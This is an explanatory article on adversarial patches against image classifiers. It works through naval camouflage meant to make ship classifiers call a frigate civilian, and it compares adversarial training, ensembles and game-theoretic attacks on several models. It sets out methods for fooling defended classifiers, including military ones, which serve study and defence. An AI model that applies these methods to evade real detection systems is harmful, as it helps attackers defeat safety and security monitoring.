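# Do adversarial training and ensembles protect classifiers against patterns generated to fool several models at once?

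## What are adversarial patches, and what are the two defences?

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region of an image, that is optimised to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. It is one kind of adversarial example, an input deliberately altered so that a model makes a mistake a person would not. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces the first effective methods for making such inputs against neural networks to 2013. Two common defences are adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, and ensembles, which combine the answers of several models. An attacker can respond to both by building a single pattern that fools several models at once, and it is far from obvious that either defence works against such a pattern.

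Ships make a good concrete case. A camera on shore photographs passing vessels, and a classifier (a model that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes) sorts them into military and civilian. Related systems are already on the market: Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, describes cameras that assign a vessel class to approaching craft, so that a port can pick out a hostile uncrewed boat among fishing boats and yachts. Suppose now that a navy paints a pattern on part of a frigate's hull, chosen so that the classifier answers "civilian". Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, simulated this on photographs for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. A person on the quay would still see a frigate, if an oddly painted one. (Whoever makes the pattern counts as the attacker,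 even a navy protecting its own ship.)

### From pixels to confidences

A computer stores a grayscale photograph as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. A neural network processes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, using constants called weights, to produce one raw score per class, called a logit. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into confidences. It exponentiates each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, so that the confidences are positive and add up to one. If the logits are 3 for military and 1 for civilian, the confidences are about 0.88 and 0.12, and the classifier labels the photograph "military". This arithmetic does not guarantee that answers given with a confidence of 0.88 are right 88% of the time.

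Training sets the weights using a loss, a number that is larger when the classifier's answer is worse. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. For a real frigate, the confidences above give a loss of about 0.13, but if they were swapped, the loss would be about 2.1. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each weight increases slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the weights repeatedly, over many images, in the direction that reduces the loss.

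An attacker can use the same machinery in reverse. He keeps the weights fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the *pixels*, and moves the pixels uphill. The simplest version takes one step:

attacked image = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Here x is the original image and ε is a small number that limits the change to each pixel. A stronger version of the attack, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within this limit after each one. Changing one pixel has almost no effect, but a photograph of 1,000 by 700 pixels has 700,000 of them, and these small effects add up because the attacker changes each pixel in the direction that increases the classifier's error.

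### Faint changes and visible patches

For years, most work on attacks and defences concerned faint changes like these, spread across the whole image. A common limit on such changes is ε = 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, and *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) also uses it. In a patch attack, the attacker changes only one region of the image but can set the pixels there to any values.

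The difference matters in practice for a ship, because a navy can paint the hull but not the sea and sky. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) also points out that many systems run without a person checking every input, so an attacker may not need to hide the change. Visible patches don't quite fit the formal definition of an adversarial example. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change that alters the classifier's answer but not a human's, and that keeps the two images close together by a human measure. A bright pattern on a hull easily meets the first two conditions, but meets the third only on a generous reading. More importantly for a defender, the two kinds of attack permit different sets of changes, and resistance to one set need not carry over to the other.

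### The patch objective

Brown and colleagues stated the attacker's problem in one line:

p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The pattern is p, and p̂ is the best one. The photograph x comes from a collection of training images, the position l from a range of places where the patch might sit, and the transformation t from a range of rotations and rescalings. The operator A applies the patch by transforming p according to t and then replacing the pixels of x at position l with the result. The attacker's target class is ŷ ("civilian", for the frigate), and Pr is the classifier's confidence in it. E is the average over all draws of x, l and t.

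An attacker who does not care which wrong answer comes out maximises the expected loss on the true class y instead:

max over p of E[ loss(A(p, x, l, t), y) ]

With only two classes the two versions push every image the same way, since any confidence that "military" loses goes to "civilian".

The attacker cannot compute an average over every possible photograph, position and angle, so they draw a few at random, compute the gradient for those, update the pattern, and draw again. This method is called expectation over transformation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced it because patterns optimised for one exact view tend to stop working when the camera moves, the light changes or the sensor adds noise. The transformations include rotation, translation and noise, and for printed objects also lighting and the printer's colour errors.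 The attacker must be able to compute a gradient through each one. For a textured object, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues modified the renderer so that, for a given pose, every pixel of the final picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant.

Athalye and colleagues note that making a pattern work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object. The attacker also chooses which real-world conditions to model, and if he leaves out spray or haze, the optimisation gives no assurance that the pattern will work in either.

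Averaging over photographs also makes the pattern universal, meaning that one pattern should work on many images. An image-specific attack drops that average and computes a new pattern for each photograph. This is easier to optimise, because the best pattern for each image does at least as much damage, on average, as the best single pattern for all of them. But it assumes that the attacker knows the photograph in advance, and a ship's crew does not know where the next one will be taken from.

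### Painting pixels or training a generator

The most direct way to solve the patch objective is to treat the pixels of p as the unknowns and adjust them by gradient ascent. Alternatively, the attacker can train a generator, a second neural network that outputs patterns. The attacker then backpropagates the gradient through the classifier and the pattern to the generator's weights, and adjusts those weights instead of the pixels. A trained generator produces a new pattern in a single pass, and if it takes the photograph as input, it can produce a different pattern for each image. Løkken and colleagues trained a generator this way, keeping the classifiers frozen.

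Other searches deliberately limit the range of patterns. To make vehicle textures look natural, *CNCA* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) samples them from an existing image generator guided by a text prompt. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) moves only the seed points of a mosaic with a fixed palette.

All of these methods produce an array of pixels. Direct optimisation could in principle find any pattern that a generator can output, but a generator cannot output every pattern that direct optimisation could find. So when a defender reports that a classifier withstands one generator, the reason may simply be that the generator searched poorly.

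### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard form, a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the weights of the classifier, x and y for an image and its correct class, and δ for the attacker's change. S is the set of changes that the attacker may make. The inner problem, the maximum, is an attack on the current model. The outer problem, the minimum, is ordinary training, except that the images are attacked ones. In practice the two alternate: take a batch of images, run projected gradient descent on each, adjust the weights so that the model classifies the results correctly, and go on to the next batch. Because the weights have changed in the meantime, the old attacked images are out of date and the trainer has to compute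 new ones. This sets the method apart from adding a fixed stock of attacked images to the training data.

If the inner maximum really is small for an image, then no change in S does much damage to it. Two conditions hide in that sentence. The promise covers S and nothing else, and Mądry and colleagues worked with faint, image-wide changes. To defend against patches, the trainer has to replace x + δ with A(p, x, l, t) and let S contain all patterns of a given size at the permitted positions. The other condition is that the search finds something close to the true maximum. A gradient search only shows that the loss can be *at least* so high, and a weak one leaves the model looking safer than it is. (Certified defences close this gap with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer on a given input.)

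For universal patterns the order of the operations changes. A single pattern has to serve all images, so the maximum moves outside the average:

min over θ of max over p of E[ loss(θ, A(p, x, l, t), y) ]

The inner value here can never exceed the image-specific one, for the reason given above. A model that resisted the best patch for each image would therefore also resist a universal patch from the same set. A model that resists universal patches may still be fooled by image-specific ones.

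NIST lists two drawbacks of adversarial training. Accuracy on clean images usually drops, and the repeated attacks require a lot of computation. The term "adversarial training" is also used for generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a classifier train against each other. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the two notions differ.

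### Three ways for an ensemble to answer

An ensemble uses several networks in the hope that they will make different mistakes. If the networks draw similar boundaries between the classes, one pattern can push an image across all of them. *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2022) argues that networks with different boundaries are harder to deceive together. How much that helps depends partly on how the ensemble combines their outputs into one answer.

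- **Averaging.** The system adds up the members' outputs for each class and picks the class with the largest total. *ATHENA* (2020), a framework that combines many weak defences, allows either logits or confidences here.
- **Voting.** Each member names one class, and the class with the most votes wins. *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020) uses this rule in place of summed logits. Under a stricter variant in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020), unanimity, an attack succeeds only if every member gives the same wrong answer.
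- **Random choice.** The system draws one member for each input, member i with probability αᵢ, and returns that member's answer. The draw does not depend on the image, so, as *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) stresses, the attacker cannot influence it. It is also cheap, since only one network has to run.

Whether a pattern fools an ensemble can depend on how the ensemble combines its classifiers' outputs. Suppose three classifiers are given an image of a painted frigate, and their confidences in "military" are 0.90, 0.45 and 0.45. The average is 0.60, so an averaging ensemble is correct. Two of the three favour "civilian", so a voting ensemble is wrong. An ensemble that picks one classifier at random, with equal odds, is right a third of the time.

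### What the attacker knows, and what he optimises against

Computing gradients requires access to the model, and researchers classify attackers by how much access they have. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker as one with little or none, and a gray-box attacker as one in between. A black-box attacker may still be able to submit images and see the model's outputs. An attacker without access to the target model may optimise a pattern on a surrogate model and rely on transfer, which means that the pattern also works on a model it wasn't optimised for. In their black-box test, Brown and colleagues trained one patch jointly on four classifiers and tried it on a fifth.

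Researchers use "gray-box" and "black-box" differently. Løkken and colleagues call an attack gray-box if the generator had access to the target's architecture or its training data, but not both. Reifschneider uses "gray-box" for an attack built on a model of the same family but a different size. Alam and colleagues call an attacker black-box if he doesn't know about the defence, even though he builds his attack on the unprotected model itself. This usage mixes up knowledge of a model with knowledge of its defence, which the review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) keeps as separate scales.

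Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that a model still classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share on which the attack reaches its goal. Goals vary, so the two figures need not add up to 100%. Reifschneider, for example, counts hiding a boat from the camera separately from having it labelled as harmless.

When judging a defence, it is more useful to know which models the attacker optimised the pattern against. In the least demanding test, the attacker optimises a pattern against undefended models and then applies it to defended ones. This measures how well the pattern transfers when the attacker has not adapted it to the defence.

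A harder test lets the attacker compute gradients through one defended model. If that model is the whole system, such as a single adversarially trained classifier, the attack is adaptive, meaning it is optimised with knowledge of the defence. If the model is one member of an ensemble, the pattern still has to transfer to the other members.

In a joint attack the attacker optimises against all the defended models together, for instance by maximising the sum of their losses. Against a random-choice ensemble he does not know which member will answer, but he may know the odds. Dbouk and Shanbhag accordingly have him choose the change δ that maximises the total probability of the members it fools:

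max over δ in S of Σᵢ αᵢ · [member i is wrong on x + δ]

The bracket equals one if member i errs and zero otherwise. With two equally likely members, a pattern that fools only one of them works half the time. To be certain of success, the attacker needs a pattern that fools both.

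## Can one generator fool several classifiers at once?

One generator can fool several classifiers at once, at least when the classifiers are undefended and the attacker can use all of them to train the generator. The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment showed this on a small scale with ships, and other researchers have shown it on a larger scale with everyday photographs. It's less clear how well the generated patterns work on a classifier that wasn't used in training.

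### From one ship classifier to seven

The Norwegian group first targeted a single classifier. In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell military from civilian vessels, then trained a generator against it. The generated patterns were very effective at confusing that network. In *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, Løkken, Brattli and colleagues (2020) found that the patterns fooled the classifier less often the more they were degraded. Loss of contrast or resolution weakened the patterns more than noise and clutter did, which is a problem for naval use because haze and distance reduce both contrast and resolution. The group also trained new generators on degraded patterns, and the first results suggested that this made the patterns more robust to degradation.

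In September 2020, Løkken and colleagues moved on to several classifiers. They made two collections of photographs from a website for ship spotters. The larger had 68,000 civilian ships and 25,000 military ships, ranging from fast attack craft to battleships. The smaller had 1,800 frigates and 1,800 cruise ships. The seven classifiers were all ResNets, a standard type of image network that comes in several depths. The group trained ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers on each collection, and one with 101 layers on the smaller collection. Each had to classify 100 frigates and 91 cruise ships with at most three errors. The group then froze the weights so that the classifiers could not learn from the attack.

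For the generators, the group picked 500 photographs of frigates and marked by hand the area of each that the pattern could cover. They blurred the edges of this area and made the pattern 90% opaque so that it would look more like paint. Before the attack, they ran two controls, filling the marked areas first with pieces of cruise ships and then with a checkerboard. All the classifiers still confidently classified the frigates as military. This rules out the simplest explanation for the attack's results, that covering part of a frigate with anything is enough to cause a misclassification.

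### Patterns made against one classifier

Løkken and colleagues trained two generators against one classifier each and tried the patterns on six photographs of frigates.

The generator trained against the frigate/cruise-ship ResNet-18 fooled that classifier on five of the six photographs. Its pattern fooled the ResNet-34 trained on the same collection once. The ResNet-50 seemed less reliable than before, but the paper gives no count. None of the three classifiers trained on the larger collection changed its prediction on any photograph.

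The other generator, trained against the military/civilian ResNet-18, easily fooled its own target. It also fooled the frigate/cruise-ship ResNet-18 on one photograph, a little transfer where the other direction had shown none. The group suspects that the difference comes from the data. The smaller collection contains only two kinds of ship, so a generator trained against a classifier of those two is never exposed to features learned from other ships. The group calls the results somewhat inconclusive, and one of them does fit badly, because the pattern made against the military/civilian ResNet-18 did more damage to the ResNet-50 trained on the smaller collection than to the one trained on the *same* collection as its target. Both patterns weakened that ResNet-50, so it may simply have been fragile. The group trained only one copy of each network, so the experiment cannot separate the effect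 of the architecture from random variation between training runs.

### One pattern for four classifiers

The third generator was trained against all four frigate/cruise-ship classifiers together, to push each one's confidence in "military" below 25%. The table compares its pattern with the one made against a single frigate/cruise-ship classifier.

| Classifier | Frigates called civilian, pattern made against ResNet-18 only | Frigates called civilian, pattern made against all four |
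|---|---|---|
| Frigate/cruise ship, ResNet-18 | 5 of 6 | 2 to 5 of 6 |
| Frigate/cruise ship, ResNet-34 | 1 of 6 | 2 to 5 of 6 |
| Frigate/cruise ship, ResNet-50 | no count given | 2 to 5 of 6 |
| Frigate/cruise ship, ResNet-101 | not tried | 2 to 5 of 6 |
| Military/civilian, ResNet-18, -34 and -50 | 0 of 6 each | not tried |

The ranges come from the paper's description, which says that every classifier labeled at least two frigates civilian and at least one military. Several of the "military" labels were also uncertain. So the joint pattern worked on all four classifiers, including the ResNet-34 that the single-model pattern had barely affected, but it fooled none of them on all six photographs. With only six photographs, the exact counts are weak evidence.

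Løkken and colleagues tested the joint pattern only on the four classifiers they had used to make it. Their abstract describes attacks on unknown classifiers as the ultimate goal, but this experiment doesn't test one. An obvious next step would have been to try the pattern on the three military/civilian classifiers, which were already trained and had completely resisted the single-model pattern. For future work, they recommend broader sets of classifiers and more black-box tests. SPIE, which published all three papers, lists no later work on adversarial camouflage under Løkken's name.

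The six test photographs may also not have been new to the generator. The paper illustrates its 500 hand-marked images with six frigates and credits the same six photographers, in the same order, for the test images. It doesn't mention setting any photographs aside. The test photographs needed marked areas too, so the paper may just have used them as a convenient illustration. But if the generator did train on them, the result doesn't show how it performs on new photographs. The failures would also be more interesting, because the generator would have missed its 25% target on photographs it had trained on.

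None of the four classifiers had a defence. They were tested separately, not as an ensemble, and we can't tell from the counts how an ensemble would have done. If each classifier was wrong on the same two frigates, for example, a vote would be wrong on both. But if each was wrong on two and the errors were spread evenly over the six frigates, no frigate would fool more than two classifiers, so a vote would at worst be tied.

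### Is it easier to lower confidence than to change the answer?

Løkken and colleagues say the joint pattern is meant to make the classifiers less confident rather than fool them completely. They reason that users want such a classifier to be very sure before they raise an alarm or let a ship pass, so doubt alone helps the attacker.

Lowering confidence is certainly easier in general. With two classes, the confidence c in "military" depends only on the gap between the two logits:

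gap = logit(military) − logit(civilian) = ln( c / (1 − c) )

A confidence of 99% corresponds to a gap of 4.6. To lower the confidence to 75%, the pattern has to reduce the gap to 1.1, and to change the answer, it has to push the gap below zero. Any pattern that changes the answer therefore also lowers confidence in the original answer, but many patterns lower that confidence without changing the answer.

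The 25% target requires more than a changed answer, since a classifier that is less than 25% confident in "military" is more than 75% confident in "civilian". The target is modest only compared with complete fooling. The gap is −1.1 at 25% confidence in "military", and would have to reach −4.6 for 1% confidence. In practice, the authors relaxed their standard for success by also counting a hesitant "military" as a partial win. For the navy, this is a weaker win than a confident "civilian", because a port that gets a hesitant answer can send the photograph to a person, who will see a frigate.

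### The average-loss objective

To attack several models with one pattern, the simplest approach is to average the patch objective over them. For M models, it becomes:

max over p of (1/M) · Σₘ E[ log Prₘ(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Prₘ is the confidence of model m in the target class, and the other symbols mean the same as in the single-model case. To train a generator on the same quantity, the attacker adds up the gradients from all M frozen models at each step and passes the sum back to the generator. Brown and colleagues and Løkken and colleagues both describe joint training of this kind, but neither group gives a formula for several models. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) does give one, a weighted sum of the losses in which the weights depend on how hard each model is to fool.

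An attacker who optimises an average over several classifiers may favour a pattern that fools only some of them, depending on which loss he averages. Suppose two classifiers label ships as "military" or "civilian", and the attacker wants a military ship classified as civilian. Pattern A leaves the classifiers 1% and 90% confident in "military", so it fools only the first. Pattern B leaves both at 25% and fools both. If the attacker maximises the average loss on the true class, −ln(confidence in "military"), he gets 2.36 for A and 1.39 for B, and so prefers A. If he maximises the average log-confidence in "civilian" instead, he gets −1.16 for A and −0.29 for B, and prefers B. The two objectives rank patterns identically for a single two-class model, but they can rank them differently for several models because the loss on the true class keeps rising as an already fooled model becomes less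 confident in "military".

This may be why a target of 25% made sense for the ships. If the loss gives no reward for pushing a classifier below 25%, the generator can improve only on classifiers that are still above 25%. The paper reports only that the loss was tuned towards this goal, so this account of how it worked is a guess.

An attack can also adjust how much weight it gives each model. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) optimises one patch against several object detectors, which are models that locate and name objects. It minimises a weighted sum of attack losses and adjusts the weights during training, with the stated aim of not concentrating on detectors with large losses. A large loss here means that the patch is failing to fool a detector, so the rule reduces the weight on the detectors that are hardest to fool.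 That may help keep the training balanced when the detectors' losses have different scales. An attacker who needs to fool every model would do the opposite and optimise for the worst case.

### Larger sets of models

Brown and colleagues optimised the pixels of a patch directly, without a generator, to make classifiers label images "toaster". They used five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19. In one experiment, they optimised a patch against all five and averaged its success rate across them. In a black-box test, they optimised a patch against four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. For comparison, they also optimised patches against single networks and tried a photograph of a real toaster, which did relatively poorly. For each patch size, they used 400 random test images and placed the patch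 at a random position in each.

A printed patch made against all five networks also worked in a physical test. VGG-16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as a banana with 97% confidence. When the patch was placed next to the banana, VGG-16 classified the photograph as a toaster with 99% confidence, but it was one of the five networks used to train the patch. Brown and colleagues also saw some transfer to a phone app whose model they had not used in training, but only when the patch filled a large part of the picture.

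The main drawback of such an attack is that it needs a large patch. Brown and colleagues point out that changing one pixel in a 32-by-32 picture, or 0.1% of it, is enough to fool a known classifier on most images if the attacker picks the pixel for each image and accepts any wrong answer. A patch that must produce one chosen answer on any photograph, at any position, and on an unknown model has to be much larger. Small patches were also less effective in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), where a randomly placed patch of 10 by 10 pixels, about 0.2% of the image, fooled a ResNet-18 on 18% of the images it had classified correctly. Choosing the place with the help of a segmentation model, which divides the image into objects, raised this to 27%. A patch on a frigate can be no larger than the hull and superstructure, which may fill only a small part of a photograph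 taken from far away.

The clearest results for a generator come from *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017), which trained one to turn ten random numbers into a universal pattern that changes each pixel by at most 10 of 255 brightness levels. Generators trained against a single network had fooling rates of 78% to 96% on that network, meaning the pattern changed its answer on that share of images. The best of them averaged 72.6% over all seven networks in the study. A generator trained on the summed losses of all seven averaged 80.1%, and its lowest rate on any network was 73.7%. On each network it fell between 4 and 11 percentage points short of the generator made for that network alone, a fairly small loss for a generator that works on all seven. Because these patterns are faint changes across the whole image, the results don't show how large a patch would need to be to do the same.

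The same study suggests that the Norwegian generators might have done better with more than the 500 photographs Løkken and colleagues had. When Mopuri and colleagues trained against a single ResNet-152, the fooling rate was 62% with 1,000 training images and 87% with 10,000. Ships are a much narrower subject than ImageNet, though, and may need fewer images.

### Classifiers left out of the training

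Joint training also helps against unknown models, but how much seems to depend on which models the attacker trains on. Mopuri and colleagues trained a generator against four networks and tested it on three others. It fooled them on 76.4% of images on average, compared with 71.3% for the best generator trained on one of the four. The test was rather easy because two of the three held-out networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, came from the same families as VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which were in the training set.

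Poursaeed and colleagues ran a harsher version, again with faint changes to the whole image. They trained a generator against VGG-16 and VGG-19, and it fooled them on 90.5% and 90.1% of images. It fooled ResNet-152, which belongs to a different family, on 54.1%. A generator trained against VGG-16 alone had already fooled ResNet-152 on 52.2%, so adding VGG-19, a close relative of VGG-16, raised the rate by only about two points. In the other direction, a pattern made against ResNet-152 fooled the VGG networks on just over 30% of images. The lopsided transfer that the Norwegian group found between ship classifiers is therefore not unusual.

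Researchers still use the left-out test for patches. *CAAP* (2026), a study of attacks on palmprint recognition, optimises each patch against six models and tests it on a seventh, using seven different models as the unknown target. It finds that its patches transfer better than those of rival methods, and that the best patch shape varies with the target's architecture. For ships, such a test would need a target from another family of classifiers. All seven Norwegian classifiers were ResNets, so even a successful trial on the three unused ones would not have shown whether the paint works on other kinds.

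## What is the strongest attack on a set of classifiers?

In theory, an attacker who doesn't know which classifier the defender will pick does best by choosing at random among several patterns. A single pattern may fail to fool some classifiers, and a defender who knows the pattern can then rely on those. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, describe this contest as a game and give an algorithm for the attacker. Their attacker adds faint noise to one photograph at a time, so only part of the theory applies to a pattern painted on a hull.

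### A game between a learner and an attacker

The defender, whom Perdomo and Singer call the learner, has n classifiers and picks one to label a photograph x. The attacker knows all n classifiers and adds noise v to the photograph. The square root of the sum of the squared entries of v may not exceed ε. The attacker scores 1 if the chosen classifier mislabels the noisy photograph and 0 otherwise. The learner loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum.

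Both sides may choose at random. The learner draws classifier i with probability pᵢ, and the attacker draws v from a distribution q. The optimal attack is the q that solves

max over q of min over i of Pr[ classifier i is wrong on x + v ]

The minimum selects the classifier that best resists the attack, so success against the others can't make up for failing on that one. Perdomo and Singer assume the attacker has full knowledge of the classifiers, partly because many practitioners use pre-trained models that attackers can also download.

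### Three classifiers and three patterns

Suppose three classifiers sort ships into military and civilian, and the attacker has three patterns for a frigate, each of which fools a different pair of classifiers. If the learner takes a majority vote, any one of the patterns makes the result wrong every time, because it fools two of the three classifiers. If she instead picks one classifier at random with equal odds, she is right one time in three, whichever pattern the attacker uses.

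She can do even better if the attacker always uses the same pattern and she knows which one, because she can then pick the classifier it doesn't fool and always be right. The attacker can prevent this by choosing among his three patterns at random with equal probability, since each classifier is then right only one time in three. Neither side can now gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

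Voting becomes safer than picking a classifier at random if each pattern fools only one of the three. The vote is then always right, two to one, while a random pick is right two times in three. So whether voting or random choice is safer depends on how many classifiers one pattern can fool.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) treats a more general case, a majority vote over many draws of a randomised classifier. The vote is safe on images where a single draw errs clearly less than half the time, provided that the number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of possible changes the attacker can choose from. If a single draw errs with probability ε on average under attack, at most 2ε/(1 − 2η) of the images have an error probability of ½ − η or more. For an average error of 10% and η = 0.1, that limit is 25%. A vote can therefore be wrong more often than a single random draw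 if the errors are concentrated on the same images.

### Multiplicative weights, step by step

With three patterns it's easy to guess the attacker's best odds. For the general case, Perdomo and Singer use multiplicative weights, a standard method for solving zero-sum games:

1. Give every classifier the same weight, 1/n.
2. Find the noise that fools classifiers with the largest total weight. This is the attacker's best response to the current weights.
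3. Multiply the weight of each classifier that this noise fools by 1 − β, where β is a fixed number no larger than ½. Then rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds, and attack with one of the T noise patterns, drawn with equal odds.

The table shows how this works on the example where each pattern fools two classifiers, with β = ½. Each pattern is named after the classifiers it fools.

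| Round | Weights of classifiers 1, 2 and 3 | Weight fooled by patterns 1+2, 1+3 and 2+3 | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1+2 (tie) |
| 2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 3/4, 3/4 | 1+3 (tie) |
| 3 | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | 3/5, 3/5, 4/5 | 2+3 |

After the third round, the weights are equal again and the attacker has used each pattern once. The equilibrium strategy is to draw from the three patterns with equal probability.

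With n classifiers, the attack comes within δ of the best achievable value after about 4 · ln(n)/δ² rounds. For five classifiers and δ = 0.1, that is 644 rounds, but Perdomo and Singer ran 30 and found that the method converged much sooner than the bound requires. The guarantee holds only if the attacker finds the true best response in step 2 of every round.

### How hard is the best response?

With n classifiers and k classes, there are at most kⁿ combinations of answers. Each combination corresponds to a region of possible images in which the attacker's score is constant. The attacker only has to find which regions are reachable within the noise limit and pick the one with the highest score. For linear classifiers, which compare weighted sums of the pixels, each region is convex (it contains the straight line between any two of its points), and a standard quadratic program finds the smallest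 noise that moves the image into it. Five classifiers with three classes have up to 243 regions, but with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet they would have up to 10¹⁵.

For a fixed number of linear classifiers, the time needed to find the strongest attack grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If the number of classifiers may grow too, Perdomo and Singer prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is the problem of deciding whether some subset of a list of numbers adds up to exactly B. They build one classifier per number, let each look at a different pixel, and use the numbers as the learner's probabilities. The attacker can then fool any subset of the classifiers, so finding noise with an expected score of exactly B solves the subset-sum problem.

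This proves only that it's hard to hit an exact score. In the constructed case, the attacker can easily reach the *highest* score by fooling every classifier. *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (2020) comes closer to the attacker's real problem. It shows that deciding whether a set of classifiers withstands every randomised attack is also NP-hard, although an optimal randomised attack needs only a bounded number of patterns. Neither result should reassure a defender much, because both concern the hardest cases and real ensembles are usually small.

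The attacker can often avoid the search through regions by using gradient descent. For a linear classifier with weights w, offset b and correct class y = ±1, Perdomo and Singer use the reverse hinge loss:

max( y · (w · (x + v) + b), 0 )

This loss is positive while the classifier is right and zero once it is wrong. The attacker minimises the sum of these losses, each multiplied by the learner's weight for that classifier. Pushing a classifier further once it is wrong does not improve the attacker's objective, whereas it would with the ordinary loss on the true class.

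The sum is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest. If some noise within the budget fools all the classifiers, the lowest possible sum is zero, and projected gradient descent gets within δ of zero after a number of steps proportional to ε²/δ². The method finds the best response when such noise exists.

If no single noise pattern fools all the classifiers, the guarantee no longer holds. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* gives an example with two linear classifiers, each chosen with equal probability. Noise in one direction fools the first classifier, and noise in another direction fools the second. Gradient ascent on the expected loss follows a direction between these two and, with the same noise budget, fools neither classifier.

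Perdomo and Singer saw a similar failure in their tests. They trained five linear classifiers on three handwritten digits and gave each a random quarter of the pixels, so that noise against one had little effect on the others. Their algorithm brought the maximum accuracy, explained below, down to 16.8% when it used the exact best response, but only to 52% when it used gradient descent. A simple attack on the averaged classifier did almost as well, at 55%.

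### The test on five ImageNet networks

For neural networks the regions are no longer convex, and Perdomo and Singer have no guarantee. They still applied the same idea to five pre-trained networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-13, VGG-19 and DenseNet-161. They used 100 ImageNet photographs that all five had classified correctly, and limited the noise so that a person couldn't see the change.

| Attack | Mean accuracy | Maximum accuracy |
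|---|---|---|
| Best attack on a single network | 70.2% | 99% |
| Attack on the averaged ensemble | 26.2% | 55% |
| One best response to equal weights | 16.2% | 36% |
| Multiplicative weights, 30 rounds | 15.1% | 24.2% |

The mean is over all five networks. For the maximum, Perdomo and Singer take the network that does best on each photograph and average over the photographs. The 55% against a single noise pattern therefore means that at least one network was still right on 55 of the 100 photographs.

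The mean alone makes the attack on the averaged ensemble look more successful than it was. A mean accuracy of 26.2% amounts to 1.31 correct networks per photograph, but all the correct answers fall on the 55 photographs where the attack didn't fool all five networks. On those photographs, an average of about 2.4 networks were still correct. An attacker can fool the average while several networks are still correct, because the wrong logits only need to outweigh the right ones. Perdomo and Singer add that the gradient of the average still includes the networks that are already wrong, which can steer the search away from better noise.

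The gap between mean and maximum accuracy matters because the learner can exploit it. The mean is her accuracy if she picks each network with equal odds. If she knows the attacker's odds, she can pick the best network for each photograph and reach the maximum, which is the highest accuracy she can get by choosing one network. Choosing well gains her only 9 points against the game-based attack, compared with 29 against the attack on the average.

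The 24.2% limit applies to choosing one network, so it doesn't limit a majority vote. In the earlier example, where each pattern fools one classifier, each classifier is right two times in three but the vote is always right. On ImageNet, a vote can't improve accuracy that much because the networks' mean accuracy is only 15.1%. On average, 0.76 of the five networks are right per image, so three or more can be right on at most 25% of images.

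Part of the improvement may come from extra computation. For the attack on the average, Perdomo and Singer started from a standard setting of five gradient steps, tried similar settings, and kept the best result. Their own method took 40 steps in each of 30 rounds and lowered the maximum by 31 points. The single best response, which also took 40 steps, accounts for 19 of those points, and running more rounds and drawing from the resulting patterns accounts for the other 12.

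### Which models should get more weight?

An attacker who can use only one pattern can still aim for the worst case, by adjusting the weights of the models while he optimises the pattern. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, do this for K models by solving

min over δ of max over w of Σᵢ wᵢ · Lᵢ(δ) − (γ/2) · Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1/K)²

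Here Lᵢ is the attack loss on model i, which is high while the attack fails to fool that model. The weights w add up to one. Without the last term, all the weight would go to the model that is hardest to fool, and could jump from one model to another between steps. The last term makes the weights more equal, and a very large γ turns the problem back into a plain average.

Wang and colleagues compared adaptive weights with equal weights in an attack on four classifiers of handwritten digits, where the attacker could change each pixel by up to 20% of the brightness range. The attack fooled all four classifiers at once on 48.17% of the images with equal weights and on 90.16% with adaptive weights. Equal weights reduced the accuracy of two classifiers to almost zero but left the other two at 41% and 35%. Adaptive weights lowered those two to 7% and 6%, while the accuracy of the first two rose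 by less than two percentage points.

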